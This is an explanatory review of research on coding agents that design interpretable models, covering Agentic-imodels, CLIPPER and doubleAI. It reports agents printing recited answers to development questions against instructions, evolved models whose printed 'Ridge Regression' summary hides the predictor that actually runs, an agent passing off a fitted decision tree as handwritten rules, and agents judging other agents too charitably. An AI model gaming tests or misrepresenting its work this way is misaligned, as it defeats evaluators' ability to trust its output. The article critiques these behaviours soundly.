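The agent repeats the usual cycle of editing, testing and revising. It records each model's name, main idea and scores in a spreadsheet file, which serves as its memory. Singh and colleagues add the 16 existing models to this file before the search begins, so the agent can see what it has to beat.

A change can improve one score and worsen the other, so the aim is to extend the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both scores. The user decides when the balance between prediction and readability is good enough.

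The prompt tells the agent to build a new model or substantially modify an old one, rather than import a known model and change its settings, and adds "BE CREATIVE!" It also tells the agent not to write the answers to the tests into the description without building a model. The agent should never pause to ask whether to continue, and if it stops anyway, a script sends it "Continue."

A run typically lasted 50 to 200 iterations. Singh and colleagues carried out nine main runs with Claude Code and Codex, each producing between 42 and 103 working models. Across these runs and a tenth that used a different reader, the agents processed about 70 million new tokens and reread about 2.8 billion tokens of earlier context, at roughly a tenth of the cost per token. The reader answered about 38,000 questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that three months of a $100 Claude subscription would cover the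 Claude Code runs.

The agent could read the development questions and their expected answers. In Karpathy's loop, reading the evaluation code gives little advantage, because knowing how the score works is not enough to make a program that predicts text well. But a printed description can contain the answer to a question. Singh and colleagues suggest that future versions keep the questions behind an interface that returns only results.

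### Whether the score measures understanding

A reader can predict a model's outputs without learning anything from the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, the readers scored above 0.7 after seeing only a task description and the class names. The classifier was wrong on half the test examples, so a reader that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. The readers evidently shared many of the classifier's mistakes, and adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

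Poché and colleagues then hid the class names behind labels such as Class_0. The best-scoring explanation linked Class_0 to "surgeon" and gave no information about how the classifier worked. Their readers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger readers might make better use of real explanations.

Agentic-imodels largely avoids the first problem. The inputs have names like x₀ and the data follow invented rules, so general knowledge does not help a reader predict the output at (2, 0, 0). The second problem remains, because a description can reveal answers without explaining the model. Some agents exploited this despite the instruction not to.

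The questions also vary in quality. Nearly every model passed the development test of which input matters most for a particular example, so that test barely separates readable models from opaque ones. In the held-out set, the reader passed 90% of prediction tests with seven to nine active inputs but only 29% of those with two to four, although the shorter calculation should be easier. It identified the one input with no effect only 7% of the time, but passed a similar development test 87% of the time. These results suggest that wording, numerical tolerance or the choice of data sometimes matters more than the description.

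For some questions, the correct answer comes from the rule that generated the data rather than from the fitted model. A model with a perfect description but a poor fit can fail those questions, so the score measures a mixture of readability and accuracy.

To check that the scores were not specific to GPT-4o, Singh and colleagues gave 41 models from one run to two other readers. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a slightly reworded prompt. Repeating the tests with the same reader changed the scores by less than 0.03 on average, so most of the disagreement reflects real differences between readers.

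These correlations show that the readers broadly agree on which models are readable. They are weaker evidence that the readers agree on the order of the best models, because the 41 include some that hardly any reader could use, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The absolute scores changed a lot. With GPT-5.4, the score of one standard model, gradient-boosted trees, fell from 0.53 to 0.15, and TabPFN's fell to about zero. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

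The choice of reader also changed what the search found. When GPT-5.4 was the reader during a full run, the agent again produced models that improved on the existing ones, but it favoured simple linear models and compact trees rather than the sums of bent lines and small steps favoured in the main runs. Readability therefore depends on which language model is the reader, and a design could lose some of its advantage when a newer model becomes the reader.

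Another limitation is that the reader cannot run the model. A coding agent with access to the fitted class could call `predict` and get 5.97 immediately, then try different inputs until it found 2.85, so part of what the search improves may be of little use to it. A good description helps more with questions that would otherwise take many calls, such as which of 20 inputs matter, and with deciding what to check. Singh and colleagues tested practical usefulness separately, on the data analysis benchmark BLADE.

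### Whether the score applies to people

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their score measures readability for humans, and they leave the question to future user studies. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the intended reader. If an agent will read the description, testing it on a language model is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended, a test with the real kind of reader on a simplified task. If a person will read it, the score is a substitute for testing with people, and nobody has yet validated it.

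Evidence from related work is mixed. *ConSim* says that language models do not replace human studies, but that conclusions from the two tend to agree. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two kinds of reader directly. People and language models saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Language-model predictions matched human ones only about 60% of the time, while random guesses would agree about half the time.

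Explanations also helped the language models more than they helped people. They raised the accuracy of the 28 human participants from 61.4% to 63.4%. In Hong and Roth's wider tests, they raised a strong language model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one's by about 30. Part of this difference may come from the rules, which let the language models decline to guess. Even so, a search that used these language models as readers could greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people. People and language models should agree more on equations, where the answer follows from arithmetic, but Hong and Roth did not test that.

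In a study by Slack and colleagues, people did clearly better with decision trees than with logistic regression. GPT-4o did about equally well with linear regression (0.69) and one type of small tree (0.66). This may be because following branches spares a person the multiplication, which is less of a burden for a language model. Small trees scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o, but linear regression remained the best existing model on the held-out tests. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison only suggests that a machine reader's ranking may differ from a human one.

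Simulation may also be the wrong target for human readers. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People who saw the formula of a two-input model were best at predicting its output. But in most of the experiments, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overestimated the price of an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference almost disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them from the apartment itself.

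None of the six categories in Agentic-imodels tests whether the reader can spot a wrong prediction. A description could score 100% and still make errors harder to notice, for people and perhaps for agents.

Researchers could afford a human check if they ran it only on the finished models. Slack and colleagues paid each of their 1,000 participants $3.50 and collected about 6,000 answers. That would be enough for three answers to each of the 200 questions for ten evolved models.

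## What the evolved regression models achieved

Claude Code and Codex produced 467 working models in the nine main runs. Singh and colleagues ranked them alongside the 16 existing models on the 65 datasets, and scored their printed descriptions on the 157 held-out questions. The best evolved models predicted almost as well as TabPFN, and GPT-4o could use their descriptions about as well as those of a linear regression. But most of these models print a description of a simpler model than the one that makes their predictions.

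Six of the runs covered three levels of reasoning effort for each agent, and the other three repeated one Claude setting with small changes to the prompt. The repeats differed from one another as much as the agents and effort levels did, so the results do not show which agent is the better designer.

### Accuracy and readability together

Models that predict well usually add up many small adjustments, and a reader has to follow all of them. This is why TabPFN, with a prediction rank of 0.16, scored only 0.17 for interpretability, while linear regression scored 0.69 but predicted much worse.

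Claude Code produced HingeEBM, which had a rank of 0.19 and an interpretability score of 0.71. That rank corresponds to an average position of about 92nd among 483 models, compared with about 77th for TabPFN. HingeEBM predicts much better than linear regression, but its gain in interpretability is only about three questions out of 157, which is within the variation between repeated tests.

Singh and colleagues highlight ten evolved models.

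| Model | Agent | Prediction rank (lower is better) | Interpretability score | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | Claude | 0.19 | 0.71 | Linear model with bends, plus a hidden model that corrects its errors |
| DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | Codex | 0.25 | 0.71 | Linear model trained to imitate large sets of trees, with blending |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | Codex | 0.29 | 0.71 | Blend of large models for prediction, short equation for display |
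| HybridGAM | Claude | 0.29 | 0.68 | SmartAdditive's display, plus a hidden random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Codex | 0.36 | 0.80 | Boosted trees for prediction, short formula for display |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | Codex | 0.48 | 0.76 | A few selected terms with rounded coefficients |
| HingeGAM | Claude | 0.49 | 0.78 | Linear model with bends |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | Claude | 0.58 | 0.73 | Linear regression on at most eight inputs, with extreme values clipped |
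| TinyDTDepth2 | Claude | 0.59 | 0.71 | Decision tree with four leaves |
| SmartAdditive | Claude | 0.62 | 0.73 | Sum of one step-shaped curve per input |

At least four of the five best predictors in the table rely on a second model that they do not print. None of the other five seems to have one, and their ranks are all 0.48 or worse. These simpler models still compare well with linear regression but are much less accurate than TabPFN.

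Singh and colleagues tested the 103 evolved models from one Claude run on 16 new datasets, covering subjects such as diamond prices, bike rentals and flight delays, to check that the prediction results were not specific to the original 65. Evolved models again offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability. The best-ranked evolved model, a version of SmartAdditive, had an interpretability score of 0.69. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an established model designed to be both accurate and readable, scored 0.49.

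The ranking of the models changed, however. HingeEBM came from the same run but was not the best evolved predictor on the new datasets. For 41 models with results on both collections, the ranks had a correlation of 0.78. The check included no Codex models, so it doesn't show how well designs like TeacherStudentRuleSpline carry over to new data.

The advantage over linear regression is also less clear with a different reader. In the run that used GPT-5.4 throughout, the evolved model WinsorElasticNet scored 0.73 for interpretability and linear regression scored 0.69, and both had a prediction rank of 0.09. Other evolved models had slightly better ranks. One, for example, had a rank of 0.07 and an interpretability score of 0.71. The size of these prediction gains is hard to judge because the ranks must be on a different scale from those in the main comparison, where linear regression was at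 0.60 or worse.

### What two of the models print

For a demonstration, Singh and colleagues fitted some of the evolved models to 300 examples from a rule with a bend in it:

y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂) + noise

Here f(x₂) is 1.5x₂ when x₂ is positive and 0.3x₂ otherwise. A fourth input, x₃, has no effect.

HingeEBM handles bends with hinge functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero until x reaches the value t and then rises in a straight line. It works in four steps.

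1. For each input, it chooses two values of t and creates hinges that rise to the right and to the left of each.
2. It fits a linear model to the inputs and hinges, using a penalty that sets many of the coefficients to zero.
3. If the remaining errors are large enough, it fits an EBM to them and adds the EBM's output to the prediction. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* describes the EBM as a modernised generalized additive model, which means a sum of separate curves for the inputs, and rates it as accurate as random forests.
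4. When someone prints the model, it combines the hinges for each input into a single slope and leaves out the EBM.

The printed equation was

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

The slopes for x₀ and x₁ are close to the true ones, and the printout correctly lists x₃ as having no effect. But the slope for x₂ is right only when x₂ is positive. The true curve equals 0.3x₂ + 1.2max(0, x₂), and step 4 adds the hinge's slope to the ordinary one, which gives 1.5 for every value of x₂. Singh and colleagues describe the printed slope as an approximation of the average effect of x₂. That average is about 0.9 if x₂ is positive about half the time.

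SmartAdditive builds its curves from 200 small steps and then smooths them. If a straight line fits the curve for an input well enough (an R² above 0.90), it prints a slope for that input. Otherwise it prints a table. In the demonstration it printed

y = 1.8974x₀ + 0.3974x₁ + 0.5368

along with a table of corrections for x₂, which range from −0.9201 when x₂ is at most −1.3747 to +2.8050 when it is above 2.2444. Smoothing allows more curves to pass the straight-line test, which keeps the printout short.

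The table below compares the outputs a reader would calculate from the two printouts when all the other inputs are 0.

| x₂ | True rule | HingeEBM's printout | SmartAdditive's printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −0.60 | −3.19 | −0.38 |
| −1.2 | −0.36 | −1.96 | −0.26 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 3.34 |

HingeEBM's printout is accurate on one side of the bend and badly wrong on the other. SmartAdditive's printout is roughly right throughout, but it is longer and the reader has to look up a value.

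Both printouts are headed "Ridge Regression", followed by a penalty value supposedly chosen by cross-validation. Ridge regression is a standard linear method, and neither model uses it to make predictions. A reader who believed the heading would expect the equation to be the whole model. Singh and colleagues do not explain the heading, which the agent may have copied from the ridge regression among the existing models.

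### Limits on size

One of two patterns Singh and colleagues found in the ten models is that the agents often put a fixed limit on the length of the description. TinyDTDepth2 never has more than four leaves, WinsorizedSparseOLS uses at most eight inputs, and other models limit the number of bends or print a single line. By contrast, the printouts of the EBM and some other strong existing models grow with the data, and those models had some of the lowest interpretability scores.

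Researchers have long used such limits to keep models readable for people. They also help a language model read them, because each extra term is another chance for an arithmetic mistake. In TinyDTDepth2 the limit applies to the model itself, so a reader can follow every prediction exactly. In TeacherStudentRuleSpline it applies only to the printed formula, and the boosted trees that make the predictions can be much larger.

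### A description separate from the predictor

Eight of the ten models also have a description that the agent optimised separately from the predictor. Sometimes the two differ only slightly, as when SmartAdditive replaces a nearly straight curve with a line. They differ greatly in RidgeRFResid, from an earlier Claude run, which prints a linear equation but adds 0.6 times the output of a hidden forest of 100 trees to its predictions. The same idea reappeared in later Claude runs as HybridGAM.

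HingeEBM's equation summarizes the data but doesn't show how the model makes its predictions. That may be enough for an analyst who wants to know which inputs matter and in which direction, but not for someone who has to explain a particular prediction. For example, when x₂ is −2, the equation gives −3.19, while the full model will output about −0.6 if it follows the data. The printout would have been much less misleading if it had said that the equation is approximate and how closely it matches the full model.

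The interpretability tests can detect a mismatch when the correct answer comes from running the fitted model. In that case, a reader who correctly calculates −3.19 fails the test if the model outputs −0.6. Questions about data with curves and thresholds are the most likely to reveal a mismatch.

But many of the questions use data generated by a simple linear rule. On that data, HingeEBM's hidden EBM makes only small corrections, so the printed equation is nearly the whole model. And when the correct answer comes from the rule, a description that matches the rule can pass even if the predictor doesn't follow it.

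A larger gap in the tests is that the two scores come from different fitted models. The interpretability questions concern models fitted to artificial data, while the prediction rank comes from models fitted to 65 other datasets, most of them real. The tests don't check whether the description of a model fitted to, say, house prices matches its predictions. A model can therefore have a simple and accurate description on the artificial data, rely heavily on its hidden part on the real data, and still score well on both.

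A person could exploit this without any search by writing a class that predicts with TabPFN but prints an ordinary linear regression fitted to the same data. Its prediction rank would be 0.16, and its interpretability score might be only somewhat below linear regression's 0.69, because it would lose marks mainly on curved data. Few people would call that class an interpretable version of TabPFN. HingeEBM is better, since its equation comes from a real part of the predictor, but readers can't tell this from the scores alone.

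Two of the Codex models may weaken the tests further. Singh and colleagues describe these models' large predictors as being for "batch" prediction, and one of the models is called DualPathSparseSymbolic. If the models use the large predictor for tables with many rows and the printed formula for a single row, the prediction score would measure the large predictor, but the answers to most simulation questions would come from the formula. Those questions would then not reveal the mismatch between the two. Singh and colleagues do not say whether the models work this way.

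### Models that printed the answers

Some agents raised the interpretability score more directly by writing some models that printed answers to the development questions, despite the instruction in the prompt.

For example, a description could contain the line "the output is 5.97 when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0". The line may be true of the model, and it lets GPT-4o pass the question about that input, but it doesn't help with any other input.

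For four of the runs, Singh and colleagues plotted each model's score on the development questions against its score on the 157 held-out questions. A group of models, chiefly from Codex at its highest effort setting, did well on the development questions and much worse on the held-out ones. The researchers read the code and printouts of these models by hand and found that the models often printed ready-made answers.

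For the rest of the models, the development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65 across 228 points. Singh and colleagues call this a strong correlation and take it as evidence that most evolved models generalise. But they calculated it after excluding the models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores, which is bound to make the agreement look better. Excluding those models requires knowing their held-out scores, so the correlation doesn't show how well the development score works on its own. Even after the exclusion, a correlation of 0.65 means that the development score accounts for only about 42% of the variation in held-out scores.

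Recited answers cannot explain the scores of the ten highlighted models, since those scores come from the held-out questions. However, Singh and colleagues chose the ten from 467 using the same held-out scores, so luck may have raised them slightly. The held-out questions are also similar in style to the development questions, and would not penalise a description that suits this style of question but is less useful elsewhere. (Ways to prevent such cheating are a matter for a later section.)

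### Data analysis with the evolved models

Singh and colleagues used the BLADE benchmark to test whether the evolved models are useful in practice. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) contains datasets and research questions from published studies and textbooks, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Eleven experienced analysts worked on the questions independently, then reviewed one another's decisions and agreed on which were justifiable.

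Singh and colleagues used 13 datasets and four agents. Each agent analysed every dataset under four conditions:

- with standard tools, such as the scikit-learn and statsmodels libraries;
- with a package of the ten evolved models, and a prompt that pointed the agent to its instructions;
- with the same prompt, pointing instead to imodels, an existing package of interpretable models;
- with the same prompt, pointing instead to interpretML, the package that contains the EBM.

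Each agent did every analysis three times. GPT-4o compared each result with the experts' analysis and graded its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. It repeated the grading three times.

| Agent | Standard tools | Evolved models | Gain | Gain with imodels | Gain with interpretML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% | −1.8% | 2.1% |
| Copilot CLI (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% | −2.4% | 3.4% |
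| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% | no figure given | no figure given |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

The agents that started with the lowest grades improved the most. Singh and colleagues report that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but their detailed results contain one exception. On a dataset about Californian schools, the grade of Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 7.9 to 7.7, a difference within the margin of error.

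The two control packages, imodels and interpretML, helped agents less than the evolved models did. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come just from the prompt recommending a particular package, and having some package of interpretable models is not enough to produce it.

The controls do not show which part of the evolved package helped. It came with instructions on how to use the models, and good instructions could improve an analysis by themselves. The short text format could also explain the improvement, in which case an ordinary linear regression that printed its results that way might do as well. Testing standard models with the same instructions and format would help separate these explanations.

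The grading is another concern because the judge, GPT-4o, was also the reader in the main search runs. The loop therefore selected models whose descriptions suit GPT-4o, and a report that quotes those descriptions may seem clearer to it. Gu and colleagues originally scored agents by checking how many of the experts' choices of variables, data transformations and statistical models appeared in the agent's analysis. A new regression package would affect that score less, because many of those choices come before any model is fitted.

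Singh and colleagues give two examples of how the evolved models helped. In a dataset of mortgage applications, the agents could see from HingeEBM's list of coefficients that gender had a small effect. Codex's grade rose from 7.2 to 8.0, and the grade of Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. In the Crofoot dataset, which concerns contests between groups of capuchin monkeys, the evolved models let agents report the direction of an effect instead of only whether it was statistically significant. Codex's grade rose from 5.9 to 8.3.

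The Crofoot result may not be an improvement. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Microsoft study, tested whether Codex could tell real data from noise on 11 of the BLADE datasets. Codex answered each research question on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It did this 100 times with the real data and 100 times with the values in each column shuffled, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names.

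Codex's yes answers passed two checks on five datasets, including the one on mortgages. On those datasets, its average answer was above 50, and its answers on real data overlapped little with its answers on shuffled data. On Crofoot, its average was below 50 and the overlap was 0.54, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical answers. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that Codex found no compelling evidence for a yes there.

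The monkey data may still contain an effect, and Rewolinski and colleagues used an older version of Codex without the evolved models. But an agent that reports a direction when the evidence is weak may be mistaking noise for an effect, and neither printout described earlier includes a margin of error. GPT-4o would still reward the agent if the experts' analysis also reported a direction. HingeEBM offers some protection because its penalty removes inputs with little effect. Running the BLADE experiment on shuffled data would show whether that protection is enough.

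Singh and colleagues also defend their interpretability score by citing a strong correlation between held-out scores and performance on practical tasks, but they report no such correlation. The BLADE experiment could not have produced one, because the agents received all ten models as a single package. Its results support the package as a whole but do not show that a model scoring 0.80 is more useful than one scoring 0.70.

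### Since publication

No independent researchers appear to have repeated the search or the BLADE experiment since the study came out in spring 2026. Khan and colleagues cited the study in June, but only to contrast it with their own work on circuits. The imodels page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, recommends the evolved package. Data analysts can find the models through that page, but the recommendation is not independent support because Singh is also the lead author of imodels.

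The most relevant criticism comes from Poché and colleagues, who recommended in September 2026 that anyone using language models to score explanations also score a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the answers. If it scores well, the test is faulty. They did not examine Agentic-imodels, but their advice applies to it. Suitable comparisons would be a class that recites answers and TabPFN combined with a printed linear regression. If that combination scored about as well as HingeEBM, the search would have found a better way to satisfy the two scores rather than a more understandable model.

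## Borderline cases: writing the readable model, building tools during training, and learning a procedure

The agents in the Microsoft study wrote classes of model that anyone can fit to new data, but a coding agent can also write a single readable model for one dataset. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes a classifier rule by rule. The language model can change the classifier but not the procedure for producing it, so by the test used so far it is applying a method rather than designing one. Kumar and colleagues nonetheless say their approach leads to new kinds of interpretable model.

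They give a practical reason for wanting such models. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages. The agents could have classified the messages directly, but METR had noticed that they tended to describe other agents' behaviour too charitably. A text pattern applies the same criterion to every message, and a person can check it.

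### One rule at a time

CLIPPER takes its main loop from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. SLIPPER builds each rule by searching for a combination of simple conditions, such as "age is at least 30", that separates the classes well. CLIPPER instead prompts a language model to write each rule, and an ordinary program runs the rest of the loop. In most experiments, the language model is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model from Google.

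1. The program gives every training example a weight and draws a sample of up to 100, favouring those with high weights.
2. The language model receives the sample, with labels and weights, and writes one rule as a short Python function. The function returns True if an example meets all of the rule's conditions.
3. The program runs the rule on the whole training set. It adds up the weights of the positive examples that the rule covers, which gives p, and of the negative ones, which gives q.
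4. It keeps the rule if √p − √q is larger than the default rule can achieve by putting every example in the same class. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts the default.
5. It gives a rule that it keeps the confidence a = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), where ε is a small constant. It then multiplies the weights of the covered positive examples by exp(−a) and those of the covered negative examples by exp(a), so that the next sample contains more of what the rules still get wrong.

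For each example, the finished classifier starts with the default and adds the confidences of all the rules that cover the example. If the total is above zero, it predicts the positive class. This takes no further calls to a language model.

In one of the datasets, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 24% of the people do, so the default starts at ½ ln(0.24 / 0.76), or about −0.57. In one run with 250 training examples, the language model first considered married people with at least a bachelor's degree, and used a tool to look up p and q (0.158 and 0.026). It added a condition of at least 40 working hours a week, then a minimum age of 30. The age condition lowered q from 0.021 to 0.016 and left p at 0.141. The resulting rule has a confidence of about 1.04. A person covered by this rule and no other gets 1.04 − 0.57 = 0.47, so the classifier predicts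 a high income.

After the program accepted two rules, the language model tried nearly the same conditions again, without the age limit. This time p was 0.045 and q was 0.057, because the earlier rules had already reduced the weights of most of the high earners these conditions covered. The language model then proposed a rule covering married managers instead, with p = 0.055 and q = 0.022, but the program rejected it because the default did better.

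Kumar and colleagues print rules from several classifiers. The last three rules in this table come from a variant that extracts a value from a medical note instead of choosing a class.

| Task | Conditions of the rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Married, at least a bachelor's degree, works 40 hours or more, aged 30 or over | Yes |
| Will this customer leave the telephone company? | Fibre-optic internet, month-to-month contract, pays by electronic check | Yes |
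| What is the patient's sex? | The note contains "woman", "female" or "girl" | Female |
| How old is the patient? | A number comes before "-year-old" | That number, in years |
| What is the platelet count? | A number in thousands per microlitre follows "platelet count of" | That number times 1,000 |

Anyone can follow these rules one at a time. Whole classifiers vary more in length. The median classifier had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the version of CLIPPER and the amount of data, but one had 74. Kumar and colleagues judge readability by these counts and do not test whether a reader can predict what a classifier will do.

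### How well the rules predict

Kumar and colleagues used eight tabular datasets on subjects such as credit, strokes and reoffending. They first ran 12 existing learners and found that SLIPPER was the strongest of the rule learners. When both systems were limited to 100 examples per rule, CLIPPER made fewer errors than SLIPPER at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%.

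SLIPPER does not normally have that restriction, so the comparison with its full version matters more to a user. Larger samples did not help the language model. It did better when the prompt included hints, which were the best single condition SLIPPER's own search found for each input. The table gives the average error in percent on the seven larger datasets.

| Training examples | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
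|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| CLIPPER with a tool that reports p and q | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| SLIPPER, using all the data | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| One request for a complete classifier | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |

The gains over SLIPPER are about a percentage point with little data and disappear by 2,000 examples. Kumar and colleagues group two of the 12 existing learners, RuleFit and boosted stumps, with the ensembles instead of the rule learners. With 250 examples, across all eight datasets, RuleFit had an error of 22.2% and boosted stumps 22.4%, compared with 22.5% for CLIPPER with hints. Each boosted-stumps model is a sum of 15 one-condition rules, which is nearly as readable as a typical CLIPPER classifier. On tabular data, CLIPPER therefore matches the best existing short models.

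Its advantage on text is much larger. Kumar and colleagues used five public datasets of spam and reviews of products, films and restaurants. They let CLIPPER write regular expressions, which can match phrases, word order and numbers. A second version, like SLIPPER, could only test whether a word is present.

| Average error on text (%) | 50 examples | 750 examples |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with regular expressions | 28.2 | 14.8 |
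| CLIPPER with single words only | 29.3 | 16.4 |
| SLIPPER | 34.2 | 26.0 |
| HS-Tree, the best other learner | 32.2 | 21.3 |

At 750 examples, CLIPPER beats SLIPPER by 11.2 points, and by 9.6 when both can use only single words. So most of the gain comes from choosing better words. A language model can identify "superb" and "delightful" as praise even if each appears only once in the training reviews, while SLIPPER has to learn that from counts. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the tables with meaningless codes, and CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

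The language model may also have seen the public datasets during its training. To check, the researchers tested on a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared only after the model's training ended. CLIPPER with regular expressions still had the lowest error at 750 examples, 6.9% against SLIPPER's 8.4%, but its lead was far smaller. The version restricted to single words did slightly worse than SLIPPER, at 9.0%. The lead could have shrunk because the model had memorised the public reviews, or because the new task was to spot papers that use machine learning. A few technical terms identify those papers, and SLIPPER can find these terms by counting.

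CLIPPER also did much better than RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes rules. On questions from bank customers, with 200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef writes a small set of rules and then revises it, and its final rules labelled only about half of the questions.

### Whether these are new kinds of model

Kumar and colleagues argue that language models make new kinds of interpretable model possible because they can write a wide range of rules. SLIPPER can search only through conditions that someone has listed in advance, and nobody could list every condition like the platelet rule in the table above, which finds a number, identifies its unit and multiplies it by 1,000.

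The medical extraction task gives the best evidence that this freedom is useful. Classifiers made of Python functions scored 93.7 on a scale that combines precision and recall, and classifiers made of regular expressions scored 90.8. They were about equally precise, but the Python functions found 91.4% of the requested values and the regular expressions found 86.0%. However, the researchers also wrote regular expressions themselves with the help of Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, and these scored 95.3. The older rule format can therefore match the Python functions' score if the rules have a better writer.

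The richer rules are also less readable. Extracting one kind of value took a median of about 82 lines of code. A programmer can follow that much code, but a doctor who wants to know why the system recorded a certain weight might not be able to.

The claim is true in the sense that weighted sets of small programs are a wider family of readable models than weighted sets of simple conditions. But the researchers chose that family. They decided that a rule could be a Python function, wrote the prompt that asks for a single list of conditions, and kept SLIPPER's way of scoring and combining rules. The language model wrote the rules. Six models from three companies scored within 1.5 points of one another, so the choice of model made little difference. Asking for the whole classifier at once, without the loop, lowered scores by up to 2.4 points.

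Kumar and colleagues also gave the same task to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent, which worked outside this loop. These agents could examine all 250 training examples and run their own programs, and they often wrote a search procedure and submitted what it found. In 10 of 24 runs, Codex with OpenAI's Sol model instead installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied its branches out as if-then rules, so the submitted classifier looked handwritten.

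The researchers wanted the agent to work out the rules by itself, so they repeated Sol's runs with an explicit ban on using or writing a learning algorithm. Sol's error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, although two of the seven datasets account for about nine-tenths of that rise. The ban made the comparison fair, but it also ruled out the behaviour closest to designing a method. An agent that writes its own rule learner, instead of installing one that people designed, has produced a procedure that others could apply to new data. Kumar and colleagues note that the finished rules do not show whether the agent wrote or installed the learner.

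### An agent inside a training run

In those experiments, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents worked on finished data. The company doubleAI has put an agent inside the training process, where it can change a neural network that is still learning. Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is behind doubleAI, which also sells a system that makes programs cheaper to run (Constantin, 2026, *doubleAI’s Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs*).

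In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), doubleAI describes a technique it calls mechanistic intervention. An agent reads a network's internal state, as an interpretability researcher would, and looks for something the network is failing to learn. It can then change the training data, the objective, the rule for updating the weights or the architecture.

When the agent changes the architecture, it often adds code layers, which are small programs that it writes and inserts among the network's ordinary layers. Training continues around them and determines how much the network relies on each one. The company argues for using programs on the grounds that ordinary training favors whatever reduces the error fastest, which may be a shortcut that works only on the training data, while a program applies the same rule to every input. Programs are poor at capturing the many loose regularities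 of language, so the rest of the network still learns those in the usual way.

The agent also builds its own measuring tools. One of the main ones, which doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, came from experiments on nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model project. doubleAI describes the phantom gradient as a measure of unmet demands. An ordinary gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a network's existing weights. A measure of unmet demands has to identify something the network lacks, such as a computation that would reduce its errors if some layer performed it. The agent ranks its candidate programs by how well they meet this demand and adds the best one to the network.

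On nanochat, the agent used the phantom gradient to find where the language model needed improvement, then wrote code layers for those places. One layer lets the model correct itself using its own recent errors. While the model is processing an input, another layer computes gradients of the model's hidden representations and uses them to correct those representations. Neural networks normally compute gradients only during training. The company calls many of the code layers "alien".

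In an experiment on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classical algorithms written out as text, the network solved problems of the sizes it had seen in training but failed on sizes in between. For example, it might sort lists of 8 and 12 numbers but fail on lists of 10. Training for twice as long did not help, so undertraining is an unlikely cause. More likely, the network had learned something specific to each size instead of the algorithm. Based on this diagnosis, the agent added code layers during training, and accuracy on the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%.

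How much we learn about the network from this depends on what the added programs do. We learn little if a layer contains most of a sorting algorithm, because the program does most of the sorting for the network. But if the layer supplies only a missing step, such as keeping track of a position in a list, the agent has identified a specific weakness in the network.

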